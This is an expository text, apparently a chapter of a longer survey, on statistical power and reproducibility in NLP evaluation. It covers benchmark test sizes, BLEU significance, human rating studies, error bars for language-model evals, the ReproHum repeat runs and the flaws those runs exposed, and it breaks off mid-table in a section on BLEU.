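Researchers can often estimate two models' agreement on test questions from validation data, a separate set of questions that they use during development. Among 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, pairwise agreement on the validation questions correlated at 0.99 with pairwise agreement on the test questions. The estimate is less trustworthy if a team has tuned its model to the validation questions.

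### Benchmarks too small for the gains they record

Card and colleagues studied GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with a prominent leaderboard. They estimated the minimum detectable effect against the best model of May 2020 and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| Data set | Task | Test questions | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
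|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Resolving pronouns | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | Recognising duplicate questions | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest data sets, the average claimed gain is well below what the test set can reliably detect. The most extreme case is WNLI, where the best model already scored 94.5%. That leaves about eight errors, and a new model would have to correct nearly all of them for the comparison to have adequate power.

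The larger data sets in the table appear to have enough power, but their average gains include large early improvements that later models were unlikely to repeat. Card and colleagues used a regression to predict the gain from the next record on each task, and it was below the minimum detectable effect on every data set except QNLI. These predictions are rough, since the predicted gain on WNLI was negative.

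The minimum detectable effects also depend heavily on the assumed agreement. For MRPC, the minimum is 0.45 points under the most generous assumption and 2.48 under the most pessimistic, so the average gain of 0.63 would be detectable under the most generous one. The 1.62 in the table comes from a regression on the predictions of ten strong models. The regression accounted for 97% of the variation in agreement, so its estimate is a much better guide than either extreme.

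Card and colleagues estimate that 46% of 57 claimed improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. Most of the papers claiming these improvements reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues checked their approach on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, where 19 of 143 submissions beat the previous best on validation data by enough to have at least 80% power. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test data, close to the expected share. For tasks like MRPC and SST-2, they suggest that researchers enlarge the test set or stop using it to compare models.

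### One BLEU point in translation

BLEU is an automatic metric that scores machine translations by their overlap with human ones. Whether or not it measures translation quality, researchers who use it need to know which differences in score could be due to chance. BLEU is harder to analyse than accuracy because it is computed over the whole test set rather than averaged over sentences.

Researchers can test a difference in BLEU between two translation systems by randomisation. They swap the systems' translations for a random selection of sentences, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the reshuffled ones, it is statistically significant.

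Simulating such an experiment would normally require a lot of fresh translated text, which is scarce because developers train their systems on most of it. Card and colleagues avoided the need for this text by measuring how much the difference in BLEU changes when they swap a single sentence. The difference didn't change for 9% to 19% of sentences, and for the rest the changes followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The changes from single swaps nearly add up to the change from swapping a whole group, so a simulation can generate the changes without any text.

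By this method, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point. Its power to detect a difference of half a point is only about 26%, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 9,000 sentences. These estimates are based on four comparisons between English-German systems, so other language pairs may need more or fewer sentences.

### Three raters and 100 items

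Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major NLP conference. In each, people had rated a new system and the best existing one on a scale, which the team converted to run from 0 to 1. The number of items was 100 or fewer in 69% of cases and above 200 in 18%. Experiments typically used three ratings per item and three raters in total, but 34% did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the number of raters. In a wider set of 97 human evaluations from the conference, 24% reported a significance test and 63% marked the best result with bold type or a star.

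To simulate a rating study, researchers have to allow for differences between items and between raters. A system may do unusually well on some items, so a different set of items would give a somewhat different result. A different set of raters would too, because raters have their own preferences, such as for long answers. A simulation in which all raters are alike will usually overstate the power.

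Card and colleagues estimated both kinds of variation from several large data sets with mixed-effects models, regressions that estimate how much raters and items vary as well as the average difference between systems. In their "high-variance" setting, which was typical of most of the data, raters' personal leanings towards one system have a standard deviation of 0.11, items' leanings 0.14, and the remaining noise 0.26. If m raters score both systems on the same n items, the squared standard error of the average difference is then

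0.11²/m + 0.14²/n + 2 × 0.26²/(m × n)

With three raters and 100 items, the variance terms are 0.0040, 0.0002 and 0.0005. The raters' leanings make up 86% of the total. The standard error is 0.068, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.19. This agrees with the team's simulations, in which the usual design had too little power for differences below about 0.2. On a 5-point scale, 0.2 is 0.8 of a point, a large gap between two competing systems.

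Adding items hardly lowers the minimum detectable effect. It is still 0.18 with three raters and 1,000 items, but falls to 0.11 with ten raters and the original 100 items. Even in a low-variance setting, the simulated studies had too little power to detect a difference of 0.05 unless about ten people rated each item.

These estimates may be optimistic. The simulations treat a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors as significant, which is reasonable for large samples, but three people give a very poor estimate of how much raters vary in general. The estimates of variation also come from a convenience sample of data sets the team could get. Card and colleagues treat them as a starting point for planning, so the calculation shows that many human evaluations probably had too little power, but it does not establish the power of any one paper's evaluation.

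The survey also does not prove that authors or reviewers suppressed disappointing results. Studies with fewer items reported slightly larger effects, as one would expect from publication bias, but the correlation was weak and not significant (Kendall's tau −0.07, p = 0.32). The weak correlation is also poor evidence against publication bias. If raters are the main source of uncertainty, a study with 200 items is scarcely more precise than one with 50, so the number of items would be only weakly related to how much effects are exaggerated.

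### Error bars for language models

Miller (2024) observed that most scores for large language models were still reported without error bars. Miller's paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate them, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that solves 84% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 78% to 90%.

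The standard error formula needs adjusting when questions come in groups. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such benchmark, DROP, the adjusted standard error was about three times as large as the unadjusted one.

Language models also differ from older systems in that they may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces the resulting noise, though it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller's formula for the number of questions includes both:

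n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect with 80% power, ω² is how much the models' expected difference varies across questions, σ² is the variance of one model's repeated answers to a question, and K is the number of answers per question.

Miller's worked example finds that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω², but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to 727. However, the example also sets σ² to zero, which is valid only when researchers can read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and the σ² of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, detecting a 3-point difference requires about 3,600 questions.

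Another of his examples, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats as advice to developers, has 198 questions. Evaluators who can't write more questions can, with little extra work, take ten answers per question instead of one, which reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected ω²).

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer benchmarks are too small for this. An AIME mathematics competition paper has 15 questions, and MLE-Bench has 75 tasks. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its perfect score were certain. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, runs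 from 84% to 100% for the same result.

In simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for simple cases and Bayesian intervals for comparisons and grouped questions. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes, but it generally did at least as well as the normal formula when they varied that distribution. The normal formula's shortfall in coverage is small at 100 questions compared with a threefold error from ignoring groups. It is serious at 20 questions, although 20 questions are too few to show much about small differences with any formula.

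### Leaderboards and safety tests in 2026

Closely ranked models are still hard to separate. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between five fairly small open models on four benchmarks, and nine comparisons between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. He counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all those of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. Four of the nine MMLU-Pro gaps were also unresolved.

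In the MMLU-Pro results, the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models depended heavily on how often both models got the same questions right or wrong. The top two models differed by only 1.18 points, but about 1,700 questions would be enough to detect the difference because their right and wrong answers were so similar. The fifth and sixth models differed by 1.88 points but needed 5,786 questions because they tended to fail on different ones.

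A gap is "unresolved" if it is smaller than 2.8 standard errors, although 1.96 is enough for significance. One gap of 0.46 points was just significant on one test (p = 0.049), but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to resolve it. Kotawala acknowledges that his measure adds nothing to the p-value for a single pair. The counts therefore don't show that four of nine rankings are wrong, but they are a good reason to report ties, particularly between the sixth and seventh models, which differed by 0.08 points.

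When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, six of the nine gaps were unresolved. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect the fourth model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth. Because that lead was concentrated in certain subjects, the adjustment raised the number of questions needed to 13,621. The adjustment is appropriate for a claim that the lead would extend to other subjects, but unnecessary for someone who only cares about these 14.

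Statistical power is even lower when the outcome being measured is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models that give harmful responses to 1% and 0.5% of prompts. Eight safety test suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect the difference. HarmBench, a widely cited suite, has 400 prompts, so the comparison is between about four harmful responses and two. Reaching 80% power with a one-sided test takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The same 400 prompts can be more useful for judging a single model. If none of them produces a harmful response, the model's harm rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.75%.

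### More raters or more items

Published advice conflicts on how to spread a fixed number of ratings across items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once ranks systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many metrics, and that collecting as many as 100 per item can be a better use of the same budget. They used simulated ratings because no existing data set had enough real ones.

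The studies conflict largely because they try to measure different things. Researchers who want to know which system is better on average gain little from collecting a second rating of the same document, because rating a new document reduces the noise in ratings just as much and also increases the sample of documents. But Homan and colleagues studied subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive, and metrics that compare a model's responses with people's responses to each item. If people disagree about a comment, a single rating can't show how they are divided, and rating other comments doesn't help.

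Both kinds of study can overlook that the same person usually rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled real ratings, sometimes ignoring who had given them and sometimes preserving the structure of raters or batches, and tested whether they could tell a good simulated model from a slightly worse one. On a data set of social media comments, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they preserved them.

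The best split again depended on the metric. For the comments, one rating per item was best for accuracy, which uses only the majority opinion, and 20 ratings were best for a metric that uses the full spread of opinions. For a set of 350 conversations, the best numbers were 40 for accuracy and 100 for the other metric. The exact figures are unreliable because the paper picks the lowest p-value from a grid of options, but they do show that no single number suits every study.

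A team can also keep the number of ratings per item the same and spread them over more people. In Card and colleagues' high-variance setting, the minimum detectable effect is 0.19 when three people each rate two systems on 100 items. It falls to about 0.08 when 100 people each rate both systems on three of the items, with the total still at 600 ratings. This change may add almost nothing to the cost of crowdwork, but it is much more expensive when raters are specialists or need long training.

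### Whether practice has changed

Several leading conferences have introduced reproducibility checklists since 2021. One checklist, reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), includes an item where authors state whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests with their main results, and which source of variation the error bars cover. The item doesn't cover whether the test set was large enough. Pandita and colleagues write that the effect of such checklists is still unknown.

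Some papers plan for statistical power. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much models' reasoning varies from run to run, justifies its 30 runs per configuration with a power analysis. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports the minimum detectable effects of its tests for bias in language models. Even so, 17 of the 52 biases it counts as detected have 95% intervals that include zero. The interval calculation treats paired answers as independent, which may explain some of these cases, but readers can't easily tell which biases are well supported.

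Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that benchmark results rarely come with any measure of uncertainty. In 2026, Kotawala found no standard for what to report alongside a headline difference in scores. Collecting only three to five ratings per item remains common, and power analysis is still rare in human evaluations.

The benefit of reporting power is clearest when a study finds no significant difference. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) used 172 cases to test a change to how language models store memories, and found a non-significant difference of 0.009. With that many cases, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, and detecting one of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper therefore concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. The study of mouse labels described earlier instead counted non-significant results as support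 for its hypotheses.

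## Repeating human evaluations in NLP, and the flaws this exposed

Repeating a rating study is a more direct test of how much its results vary than a power calculation, which only predicts the variation. NLP researchers had seldom repeated human evaluations before ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz with about 20 partner laboratories. The project aimed to learn which features of a human evaluation, such as the number of raters or the difficulty of their task, affect how repeatable its results are. Its members call a repeat run a "reproduction", but each one collects new ratings from new raters, so it is closer to what HCI researchers call a replication.

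### The search for experiments to repeat

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes how hard it was to find experiments suitable for repeating. Belz, Thomson and colleagues began with 177 papers published between 2018 and 2022 in ACL, a leading NLP conference, and its sister journal TACL that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They removed 61 that reported no new human evaluation, would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat, ran over a long period, or needed specialists such as doctors. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for anyone to repeat the experiment. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers and the type of participant in 37.

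The team then emailed the authors. Even after reminders, it received replies for only 39% of the papers. Many of those who replied could not help, most often because the author had left the job, usually a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files. The team received enough material to continue with 20 papers, which contained 28 experiments. It could establish all the details it wanted for 20 of those experiments, from 15 papers. Those 15 papers are 13% of the 116, a figure that later papers often cite.

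*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure of about 20%, which seems to be the 20 papers with helpful authors (17%) rounded up. It also reports a check of the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers, of which one (5%) was repeatable from public information. A sample this small is compatible with a true share of up to about 25%, but the result agrees with the larger count. The details also show how little most papers disclose. Among the 26 experiments in the random sample, the type of participant was clear for 14, the instructions for three, and whether participants had any training for one.

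The team had planned to compare experiments that differed in the number of raters, the complexity of the task, and the raters' training and expertise, which makes 18 combinations. Only 20 experiments were usable, and they were spread unevenly across these combinations, so the team settled for six. While preparing to repeat them, it found errors in five.

If Belz and her partners repeated a faulty experiment exactly, they would repeat its faults, but if they corrected it, they would no longer be repeating the same experiment. They decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version so that they could compare the two new results. This design tests whether a procedure gives stable results, not whether the published result was right, though the project's later reports also compare each run with the original. From 2024 the project also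 stopped trying to match every detail. Where the original procedure was unclear, the laboratories agreed on a sensible solution, on the grounds that a good evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences.

### What the repeat runs found

Belz and her co-authors reviewed early repeats of human evaluations, from 2020 to 2022, and found none in which all the system rankings matched the original, although the rankings for three individual criteria did.

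Since 2023 the partner laboratories have reported their results through ReproNLP, a yearly "shared task" in which several teams work on a common set of problems. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) covers 14 of their runs, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers eight more. Both papers compare how the original and repeat runs ordered each pair of systems in an experiment. Across both papers, the order matched for 116 of 154 pairs, or 75%, where guessing would match about half. In 11 of the 22 runs, every pair matched.

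Two laboratories repeated seven of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the repeats with each other.

| What the raters judged | Raters in each repeat run | Pairs in the original order, first laboratory | Pairs in the original order, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2021 paper) | 120 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2022 paper) | 180 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
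| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of text from a controllable generator | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

In the fact-checking experiment, three raters ranked a human-written explanation and two machine-written ones for each of 40 claims. The human text had the best average rank in the original, at 1.48, followed by the two systems at 1.68 and 1.89. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, found the same order and concluded that their results supported the original. In the other laboratory's repeat, the human text came last, at 2.18. Anyone who had seen only one of the repeats would have been too confident in its result. Both laboratories also recalculated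 the original averages from the raw ratings, but their figures matched neither the published ones nor each other's.

The meeting summaries had four raters and only ten items per system. Card and colleagues' high-variance figures imply that a study of this size can, at best, reliably detect differences of about one point on its 5-point scale, but the six automatic systems originally differed by no more than 0.6. Much of their order was probably luck, so a repeat run had little to confirm. Luck is a less likely explanation for the scores of the human-written summaries, which were 4.70 in the original, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. The low score suggests that the raters in that repeat understood the task differently.

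An even larger reversal came from an experiment that only one laboratory has repeated, in which two raters looked for factual errors in scientific definitions from three systems. The share of definitions that both raters marked as wrong was 16%, 33% and 67% in the original experiment, and 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. The fourfold difference between the best and worst systems had disappeared, and the system that originally had the fewest errors now had the most.

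Some apparent contradictions matter much less. In the comparison of document summaries, the two systems had average ranks of 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study, and 1.49 and 1.46 in the repeat, which reversed their order. The 0.03 gap in the repeat could easily be noise. The overviews count it as a failure to confirm the original order because they compare rankings regardless of whether either difference was significant.

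Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task as the human raters in the three experiments from the 2025 overview that had conflicting results. In the experiment on factual errors, the models' rates were 25%, 35% and 85%, in the same order as in the original. The models' results also supported the original result on document summaries, but were inconclusive for the third experiment, on rewriting sentences in another style. Belz and colleagues infer that a human result is more likely to be right if the models' results strongly support it. This is weak evidence at most, because models may share biases with one another and with one group of raters.

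The series has probably ended. The 2025 edition had no entries from outside the project, its overview said it would likely be the last, and there appears to have been no 2026 edition. Some experiments still have only one repeat run.

### Close scores, stable rankings and the number of raters

Whether a repeat evaluation confirms the original depends on whether the scores have to match or only the conclusions. In one experiment, two researchers counted repetitions in text from six versions of their own system. They found 79 and 41 in two of the versions and at most one in each of the others. New raters counted 156 and 84 in those two versions and between 9 and 13 in each of the others. The new counts are much higher, but the two sets have a correlation of 0.99, and both support the conclusion that two versions produce much more repetition than the others.

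The overviews measure how close the scores are with CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two runs, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, once the scale is shifted to start at zero. For example, scores of 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat on a scale from 1 to 5 become 3.71 and 2.85, which gives a CV* of 26. Belz and Thomson call values up to about 10 good, those from there to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. By those limits, roughly eight of the 26 results collected from 2023 to 2025 are good, 13 are medium and five are poor.

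CV* depends on how far scores are from the bottom of the scale, which makes such labels hard to trust. In the document summary experiment, one system had an average rank of 1.38 in the original and 1.27 in the first repeat, with 1 as the better rank, which gives a CV* of 34. If the researchers had given the better summary a 2 instead, the averages would be 1.62 and 1.73, and CV* would be 16. The result would move from poor to medium even though every rater had made the same choices. On scales from −100 to +100, differences between runs look small because most systems score near the middle, which CV* treats as 100 points above zero.

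With that caution, the number of raters seems to matter. CV* was below 23 for 13 of the 14 results where the original experiment had seven or more raters, but for only four of the 12 where it had fewer, and three of those four came from a single experiment. This fits Card and colleagues' estimate that raters' personal leanings are the largest source of noise. But the larger groups were often crowdworkers making simple choices between two texts, while several of the small groups had harder tasks, such as counting repetitions or checking facts. Belz and colleagues noticed that complex tasks tended to have worse results, and 26 results are too few to separate the two explanations. Having many raters also doesn't guarantee that a result will repeat, since the fluency comparison with more than 90 raters confirmed only half of the original order.

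### The flaws, and what each does to a result

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes the errors the project found in its first six experiments, which came from five papers. Researchers had improperly excluded data in three of the six experiments. Two experiments had coding errors, two had reporting errors, and one had a faulty form for entering ratings. In one, researchers had published crowdworkers' identifiers, which breached their privacy but didn't affect the results. To protect the original researchers, the paper names nobody and changes the setting of most examples to summaries of basketball games.

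One coding error caused a script to undercount factual mistakes in summaries. An annotator marked each mistake, and the script stored them in a Python dictionary, which keeps one value for each key. The key was the game and the sentence, so a second mistake in the same sentence replaced the first. In the paper's example, the annotator marks two wrong numbers and two wrong names, but the script loses one of the wrong numbers. Such an error helps the worst systems most. If one system makes one mistake in each of ten sentences and another makes three in each, the script will record ten mistakes for both.

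The other coding error was in a script that prepares comparisons for crowdworkers. The script should have loaded the output of three new systems, a baseline and some human-written texts, but the line for system 3 pointed to the file for system 2, so raters would have seen system 2's output twice. They would have had no reason to prefer either copy, and the researchers would probably have concluded that the two systems were equally good. The original researchers say they introduced the mistake after running the experiment, while documenting their code. If so, their results are unaffected, but anyone who used the published script to repeat the experiment would have tested the wrong systems.

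The faulty form asked participants to count the sentences in a text, rate each one, and type the ratings into a single cell, separated by commas. During the repeat run, some participants entered two ratings for a text with three sentences. If a participant skips the second sentence, the third sentence's rating is recorded as the second's, and nobody can detect the error from the spreadsheet.

Excluding data can create agreement that wasn't there. In a seventh experiment, outside the six, four people rated the fluency of each sentence, and the researchers discarded any rating more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the median. The MAD is the median distance of the ratings from their own median, so this rule will usually discard about half of them. The common rule discards only ratings more than three MADs away, which removes about 4% of normally distributed data.

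Suppose the four ratings are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their median is 1 and their MAD is 0.5, so the one-MAD rule discards the 2 and the 0, leaving two people in perfect agreement. If the ratings are 2, 2, 0 and 0, the MAD is 1 and all four stay. The rule therefore removes mild disagreement but keeps complete disagreement, which is nearly the opposite of what an outlier rule should do. Thomson and colleagues discovered the rule when they could not recreate the published numbers from the raw ratings. It had made the raters' agreement look much higher than the usual outlier rule would have.

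In other experiments, researchers dropped participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without recording which answers led to exclusion. In one case, they kept the full set of ratings only for the participant they considered most experienced. Researchers who choose raters after seeing their answers can bias the result towards the one they hope for, even unintentionally, and significance tests then no longer limit the false positive rate.

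The reporting errors were simpler. One paper listed 50 items for each of two conditions, when only 25 had been selected for each. A margin of error calculated from the published number would be about 30% too narrow. Another paper gave different percentages for the same system in the text and in a figure.

### From "all but one" to "every"

Belz and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that one of these six experiments had none of the flaws they listed, but Thomson and colleagues later reported flaws in all six. The earlier paper also said that the team was "still discovering more", so the team most likely found a flaw in the remaining experiment over the following months. In one case, the original researchers found a reporting error themselves after the team contacted them.

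Researchers tend to find more flaws when they search for longer or have more material to search. Thomson and colleagues cite John Carlisle's study of trials submitted to a medical journal. Carlisle identified flaws in 44% of the trials for which he had data on individual patients and in 2% of those for which he did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to treat the absence of visible flaws in a paper as evidence that the experiment had none.

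If the six experiments were a random sample, finding flaws in all of them would mean, with 95% confidence, that more than about 61% of human evaluations in NLP are flawed. If the rate were 61%, all six would be flawed about 5% of the time. Two of the experiments came from the same paper and were probably run with the same habits and code, so counting five papers is safer, which lowers the bound to about 55%.

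However, the sample was not random, because it came from the small minority of authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them. The team also chose the six experiments for their mix of raters and tasks. Authors who keep and share their files are probably more careful than average, in which case the true share of flawed experiments would be higher. Thomson and colleagues see no reason to assume that experiments with missing materials have fewer flaws. No confidence interval accounts for this kind of selection, so the 61% is best taken as a rough indication that flaws are common.

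Two of the six experiments had only reporting errors, in one case along with the privacy breach, so their rankings of systems may still be sound. Thomson and colleagues do not estimate how many published conclusions would change if the errors were corrected. Carlisle judged 26% of the trials with patient data to be worthless, and in the blog post *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter suspects that a careful analysis would find at least as high a share of fatally flawed experiments in NLP. He may be right, but six experiments are too few to estimate that share.

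Reiter is more persuasive on why nobody had noticed the flaws. Reviewers usually don't have the code, the raw ratings or a working copy of the rating form, and they lack the time to check them. Researchers therefore have little incentive to spend time on checks that won't improve their chances of acceptance. Corrections after publication are also rare. Between 2013 and 2022, TACL published only one for an error in running an experiment.

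### From lists of pitfalls to an audit

Earlier critics had mostly examined what was visible in published papers. In 2019, van der Lee and colleagues drew attention to poor experimental standards in human evaluation. A year later, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of these evaluations and found incomplete reporting and confusion over what researchers were measuring. In one experiment that ReproNLP teams repeated, for example, raters scored the "readability" of questions and answers for children's stories, but the instructions defined readability as correct grammar and clear language, which are two other criteria. Gehrmann and colleagues brought many of these criticisms together in the 2022 survey described earlier.

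In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the concerns raised in them into 22 kinds. Of the 192 papers from NLP venues, 90 dealt with metrics, a category that includes human evaluation, and only 17 with reporting. Many of these concerns do not appear explicitly in the checklists that conferences ask authors to complete.

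In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) audited what papers now report about human evaluations of systems that write longer texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. They started with 9,172 papers from five NLP conferences between 2023 and 2025, used keywords and language models to find those with human evaluations, and coded 284 by hand, all from 2024 and 2025. The coders checked each paper against 20 criteria and gave credit for any information, however little.

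| Reported in the paper | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| What the annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of items annotated | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines for annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited annotators | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of annotations | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |
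| A power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

The median paper met seven of the 20 criteria. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues still expected most papers to meet 15 or 16. Only five met more than 13. Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three. About 29% of papers gave no information about the annotators' background. Of the rest, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors, who want their system to do well and may recognise its output.

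The audit has weaknesses too. Mei and colleagues measured agreement on only five papers, where the coders matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. After training, each coder worked on separate papers, though a lead author checked 105 of them. Given this level of agreement, individual figures could be off by several percentage points. The finding about power analysis is more reliable. If 2% of papers had reported a power analysis, a sample of 284 would have contained five or six on average.

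It is unclear whether reporting has improved. The number of annotators was missing from 23% of these papers, compared with 51% of the papers in ReproHum's search. But Card and colleagues could not find the number of raters in 28% of rating experiments from 2019, so the difference between the two newer figures, 23% and 51%, may come from which papers were chosen or how strictly the coders read them. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement when researchers used human ratings to check a language-model judge, where unreliable ratings are especially harmful.

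### Remedies and the evidence for them

Thomson and colleagues recommend several precautions, and each would prevent some of the flaws and miss others.

Preregistration deals best with improper exclusion. A team that has to write down its outlier rule in advance can't choose one after seeing how it affects agreement, and may notice that a one-MAD rule discards half the data. A written plan also lets others tell a mistake from a decision. In one experiment, the researchers had not shuffled the items between participants, although their files showed they had at least considered it, and nobody could tell whether they had skipped it on purpose. Preregistration would not have caught either of the coding errors.

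Pilots are more likely to catch errors in the materials. A few people working through the comma-separated form would probably have revealed the problem, as participants in the repeat run did. A pilot would catch the dictionary error only if its data also went through the analysis script and someone compared the output with a count by hand, because the script runs without an error message and produces plausible numbers.

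Automation prevents some errors. A form with a menu for each sentence won't accept two ratings for three sentences. A short check that the texts in a comparison differ would have caught the script that loaded system 2 twice. Programs can also write results straight into a paper's tables, which avoids copying errors. Even specialists make these. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph about their own audit to show how briefly authors can describe an evaluation. It gives the coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

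Automated scripts can also contain errors, which are then repeated for every item. Thomson and colleagues therefore advise having a second researcher review each piece of code, or write an independent version and compare the results. They cite a software engineering estimate of one or two defects per 100 lines in code that has not been rigorously checked.

Shimorina and Belz published the Human Evaluation Datasheet in 2022 to address missing information. Researchers use this form to record who the raters were, what they judged, which answers they could give, and how the ratings were collected and processed. Like the SPHERE card, it describes an evaluation but does not test it. The form would have made many of ReproHum's emails unnecessary if authors had filled it in while they still had their files. Conference checklists have a similar purpose, but nobody else checks the authors' answers,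 and Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that papers still do not come with enough material for others to repeat their experiments.

There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces errors. Nobody seems to have compared the number of flaws in human evaluations with and without preregistration, pilots or datasheets. The argument for them is that they would have prevented known mistakes, which is convincing for a specific measure like a test for duplicate files, but much less so for a long form. Carlisle's study is the closest thing to evidence for sharing raw data. It supports the claim that sharing data helps others find errors, but this may or may not make researchers more careful.

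ReproHum's repeat runs suggest that even a complete record of the procedure cannot make up for differences between raters when each run has only three. The project asked its laboratories to complete the datasheet, follow a common procedure, use the same materials, and resolve any gaps in the same way. Two laboratories still reached opposite conclusions about the human-written fact-checking explanations.

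## BLEU and the validation of automatic metrics

Differences between raters disrupted several of the ReproHum repeats, but they can't affect the scores of an automatic metric. Those scores may still not be meaningful, and machine translation is the only area of NLP where researchers routinely test whether they are. Since 2008, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly shared task that compares metrics with human judgments. BLEU, the best-known metric, is older than the task and has appeared in it throughout.

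### How BLEU scores a translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU in 2002. It compares a machine translation with one or more human translations, called references. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of the machine translation's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. It counts a word only as many times as the word appears in a reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the". BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares.

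These shares do not measure what the translation leaves out, so BLEU applies a brevity penalty. If the translation has c words and the reference has r words, where r is larger than c, BLEU multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c).

Suppose the reference is "the nurse gave the patient a glass of water".

| Translation | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
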